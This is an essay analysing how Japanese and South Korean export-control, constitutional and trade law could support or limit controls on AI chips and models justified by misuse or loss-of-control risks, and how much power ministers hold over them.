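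Court challenges are slow even when they succeed. The ban on online drug sales had been in force for three years and seven months when the Supreme Court struck it down. An AI chip on sale at the start of such a case would probably be two generations old by the end.

### Would AI safety count as "international peace and security"?

The legal answer may depend on which AI safety risk worries the government. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they can't stop it.

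METI could more easily justify a control aimed at misuse. The ministry already controls fermenters and spray dryers because they could help to make biological weapons, and a model that could guide someone through the same work poses a similar danger. The risk that a model would help a foreign army break into computer networks could also justify a control. The risk of ordinary fraud would not, even on a very large scale, unless the government could connect it to relations between states.

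To defend a control aimed at loss of control of AI, the government would first argue that "international peace and security" is a broad phrase, which the Act does not define or limit to deliberate attacks by states. In 2014 the UN Security Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had caused it deliberately. An AI system that escaped human control could do damage in many countries at once, and governments might blame one another for it. Judges would also be reluctant to overrule the Cabinet on how serious such a danger was, just as the court in 1969 declined to judge Japan's choice to join COCOM.

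A company could answer with the other half of that 1969 ruling, in which the court rejected as too indirect the government's argument that an export would lead to retaliation and the retaliation to economic harm. The argument for controlling chips involves more steps, since someone may use an exported chip to train a model, which may escape control and may then cause an international crisis. The Act also ties controls to particular goods going to particular regions. That makes sense for a missile part on its way to a hostile army, but a careless developer is as dangerous in Osaka as in Shanghai. If the government left Japanese developers free to take the same risk at home, a licence requirement for exports would be hard to defend as the "minimum necessary". The company could also point out that the Diet passed the 1987 amendment with Soviet submarines in mind.

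The company has the better argument under the law's present wording, at least against an export control justified only by the risk of losing control of AI. In practice, METI would rarely rely on that risk alone. Powerful chips and models have obvious military uses, and the ministry could give those as its reason, which would probably work for chips.

METI's defence might fail if the government's statements contradicted it. In 1969 the judges looked past the economic wording of the refusal to the real reason behind it. If Japan joined an AI agreement whose preamble mentioned only accidents, and METI then justified its ordinance by the needs of foreign armies, a company could cite the preamble in court. Negotiators could prevent this by stating in the agreement that the risk threatens international peace and security. This would not bind a Japanese court, but it would make METI's position much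 easier to defend.

### South Korea's limits on delegation

South Korea's constitution has more detailed rules on delegated rulemaking than Japan's. Under Article 37(2), the state may restrict people's rights only by an Act, and only when necessary for national security, public order or public welfare. Article 75 lets the president make decrees on matters that an Act delegates within a specific scope. Article 95 lets ministers make ordinances under an Act or a decree. Together these articles forbid blanket delegation, in which parliament hands over a subject without setting limits. People must be able to predict from the Act roughly what the rules under it will contain.

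None of the three articles mentions public notices, which MOTIR uses for its control list. The Constitutional Court ruled on this in October 2004, in a case about insolvent financial firms. It held that the constitution's list of rule types only gives examples, so an Act may leave binding details to a notice, but only for technical or minor matters that the legislature cannot sensibly settle itself. Some judges thought the constitution permits only the types it names.

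The court is stricter where breaking a rule is a crime. Since 1991 it has allowed an Act to delegate part of the definition of an offence only when there is an urgent need or some other unavoidable reason. The Act itself must also make clear what sort of conduct is criminal and how severe the punishment can be. Exporting a strategic item without a licence carries up to five or seven years in prison, so MOTIR's list has to meet this standard.

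The Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on the list of strategic items. The list would probably survive a challenge because it is highly technical, it changes often, and the Foreign Trade Act sets its purposes and penalties. The requirement to follow the international export control groups also helps, because a company can look up what those groups have agreed.

The 2024 amendment weakened that last argument. MOTIR can now also base controls on comparable multilateral cooperation, and governments don't always publish what they agree in small groups. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands never announced their January 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools. If MOTIR based a control on an unpublished deal like that, a company could fairly object that nobody could have predicted the control from the Act. Publishing the AI agreement would remove much of the basis for this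 objection.

The South Korean Act suits AI safety somewhat better than the Japanese one. It mentions national security, which a system that could disable the country's banks or power supply would threaten even if it affected no other country. South Korea's constitution also accepts public welfare as a reason for restrictions. A government lawyer could therefore defend an export control meant to prevent loss of control over AI without proving a danger to world peace.

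A company could reply that the decision to treat AI accidents as a security matter is neither technical nor minor, so it belongs in the Act. It could also argue that the control is disproportionate. The Constitutional Court tests whether a restriction has a legitimate purpose, whether it helps achieve that purpose, whether a milder restriction would do, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. A licence rule that stops a developer in Seoul from sending its model to Singapore, but lets it run the same model at home without any precautions, might fail the second test. Article 3(2) of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act, in its 2016 text, also requires the government to keep trade restrictions to the minimum necessary.

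A company can ask an ordinary court to disregard an unlawful notice, for example as a defence in a criminal trial. It can also complain directly to the Constitutional Court if the notice itself affects its rights. It must file the complaint within 90 days of learning of the effect and within a year of the effect, so a company that waits to see how MOTIR handles its licences could miss the deadline.

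### How long the public has to comment

Both governments normally have to publish a draft before they make a rule, but the required periods are short and both laws allow exceptions.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Normal minimum | 30 days for Cabinet Orders and ministerial ordinances | 20 days for public notices, 40 days for decrees and ordinances |
| Shorter period | Possible for an unavoidable reason, which the ministry must publish | At least 10 days for a notice, if the need is urgent |
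| No comment period | Urgent need in the public interest, or a minor change | Urgent cases, or a draft whose publication would seriously harm public safety or welfare |

South Korea's Administrative Procedures Act also exempts security or diplomatic matters if following the procedure would gravely harm the national interest. MOTIR could try to use this exemption to keep a control secret until the day it took effect, for instance to prevent a rush of chip exports. In Japan, a ministry that skips the comment period has to publish its reasons when it issues the rule.

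The two ministries have mostly followed the normal procedure for their control lists, though the Korean ministry allowed only the minimum in December 2024. Japan skipped this step for its urgent sanctions on Russia in 2022 and left no time for it when it tightened controls on chemical exports to South Korea in 2019.

Public comments can improve the wording of a rule but don't often stop one. The health ministry received 2,353 comments on mail-order drug sales, 2,303 of them in favour of allowing more such sales, and imposed the ban anyway. But when the Supreme Court later struck down the ban, it gave weight to doubts among consumers, experts and even parts of the government about whether the ban was needed. An AI company that expects to sue should therefore put its objections on record during the comment period.

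### Trade law and the 2019 complaint

WTO members may tax exports, but Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids them to ban or restrict exports by other means, including licences. Article I requires them to treat all members equally. A rule that makes it harder to send AI chips to China than to Canada could break both articles unless an exception applies.

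The usual defence is Article XXI, the security exception. It lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. One is trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, which would cover chips for a foreign army. Another is a war or "other emergency in international relations".

For decades some governments, above all the United States, argued that each country could decide for itself when the security exception applied. A WTO panel rejected this in April 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. It held that the panel decides whether there is an emergency. The government must name its security interests in good faith, but its measures need only be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine were plainly in crisis.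 In December 2022 other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency serious enough to qualify.

An export control aimed at military use of AI has a decent chance of being upheld under these rulings. One aimed at keeping AI under human control fits them less well, since a risky technology is not by itself an emergency between states. Article XX might serve better for that purpose. It allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided that they don't discriminate without good reason between countries where conditions are the same. A government relying on it would have to explain why it trusted developers in one country more than in another, and what it was doing about its own developers.

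South Korea's complaint over the 2019 measures could have settled how far WTO rules limit export licensing. South Korea asked Japan for consultations on September 11, 2019. It argued that Japan had singled it out for political reasons, had restricted exports by replacing bulk licences with individual ones, and had administered its rules unfairly. Japan answered that it had only returned South Korea to the normal procedure, that exports could continue with a licence, and that it needed to be able to check where sensitive chemicals were going. It also maintained that the WTO was a poor place to judge a national security measure.

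South Korea had a fairly strong case on equal treatment, because Japan had changed the rules only for South Korea, days after talking publicly about a loss of trust. Its case that Japan had restricted exports was weaker, since METI did issue licences. The WTO never decided either point. South Korea paused the complaint in November 2019, revived it in June 2020, and obtained a panel that July. The two countries' leaders met in March 2023. Japan then eased the measures and South Korea withdrew the complaint, as The Asia Business Daily reported.

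The complaint had been open for three and a half years. It may have given Seoul something to trade away at the end, but it did not force Japan to change anything. A ruling might not have either, because a losing government can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The dispute then stays unresolved. *경제안보 관련 법률들의 헌법적 근거와 한계* (Kim Wan-gi, 2026), a study of the constitutional limits on South Korea's economic security laws, describes the WTO's dispute settlement as effectively paralysed.

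China is the WTO member most likely to complain about an AI control. It brought a case against American chip controls in December 2022, which does not appear to have led to a ruling. It has since restricted its own exports to Japan, which applies pressure much faster than a WTO case. Trade law may still influence how Japan and South Korea write their rules, since both depend on exports and like to be seen obeying the WTO. METI usually applies its controls to every destination and then makes the paperwork easier for some, which helps because the rule looks neutral.

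### Should ministers have this much power?

The democratic objection is that a few officials could make important AI policy with little public scrutiny. The Diet added the peace and security ground to the Act in 1987 because of machine tool exports. A minister could now try to use the same few words to decide which countries get Japanese AI chips and which foreigners may use a Japanese model. The control lists are public, but few people outside the affected companies read them. Individual licence decisions are normally known only to the ministry and the exporter, so the public can't see how strictly officials apply a rule.

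Published reasons can be very short and uninformative. When the Cabinet put South Korea back on the list of trusted countries in 2023, the explanation METI published with the order was a single sentence referring to recent international circumstances surrounding Japan's economy. Nobody could tell from it whether South Korea had improved its export controls, which was supposedly what the dispute had been about.

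Defenders of the system reply that parliament did decide. It chose the purpose, set the penalties, and can take the power back at any time. Legislators can't sensibly vote on how many micrometres of silicon an etching machine removes per minute. A licence requirement is also easy to undo, since a ministry can repeal it or approve more applications. Waiting for a statute can do permanent damage, because no later law can bring back model weights that a developer has already sent abroad.

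The point about speed is a good one, but controls are only partly reversible, because a Chinese chipmaker that has switched to a local supplier may never come back, however quickly METI lifts them. The fact that parliament set the law's purpose justifies a control only if that purpose covers the risk, and sometimes nobody knows whether it does. This is not a serious problem for a chip threshold with an obvious military reason, but it is for a control on who may use a model, or for any rule based mainly on fear of accidents. Those controls ought to go to parliament.

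Article 10 of Japan's Foreign Exchange Act already lets the government act at once, as long as it asks the Diet for approval soon afterwards. The Diet could extend that procedure to AI controls that go beyond the traditional military purposes. A government with a majority would usually win the vote, but the minister would have to explain the rule in public, and opponents could ask what it was for. Questions in parliament can have an effect even without a vote. A week after the Ohkawara judgment, METI's minister told a Diet committee that the ministry would consider amending the ordinance to make its controls clearer, and the new wording for spray dryers followed that November.

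In South Korea, ministries must send new decrees, ordinances and notices to the relevant committee of the National Assembly within ten days. The committee must check whether decrees and ordinances comply with the law, but it has no such duty for notices. MOTIR's list of strategic items is a notice, so it gets less scrutiny than many much less important rules. The Assembly could correct this by requiring the committee to check notices that carry criminal penalties. This wouldn't slow MOTIR down, because the check comes after the rule is made.
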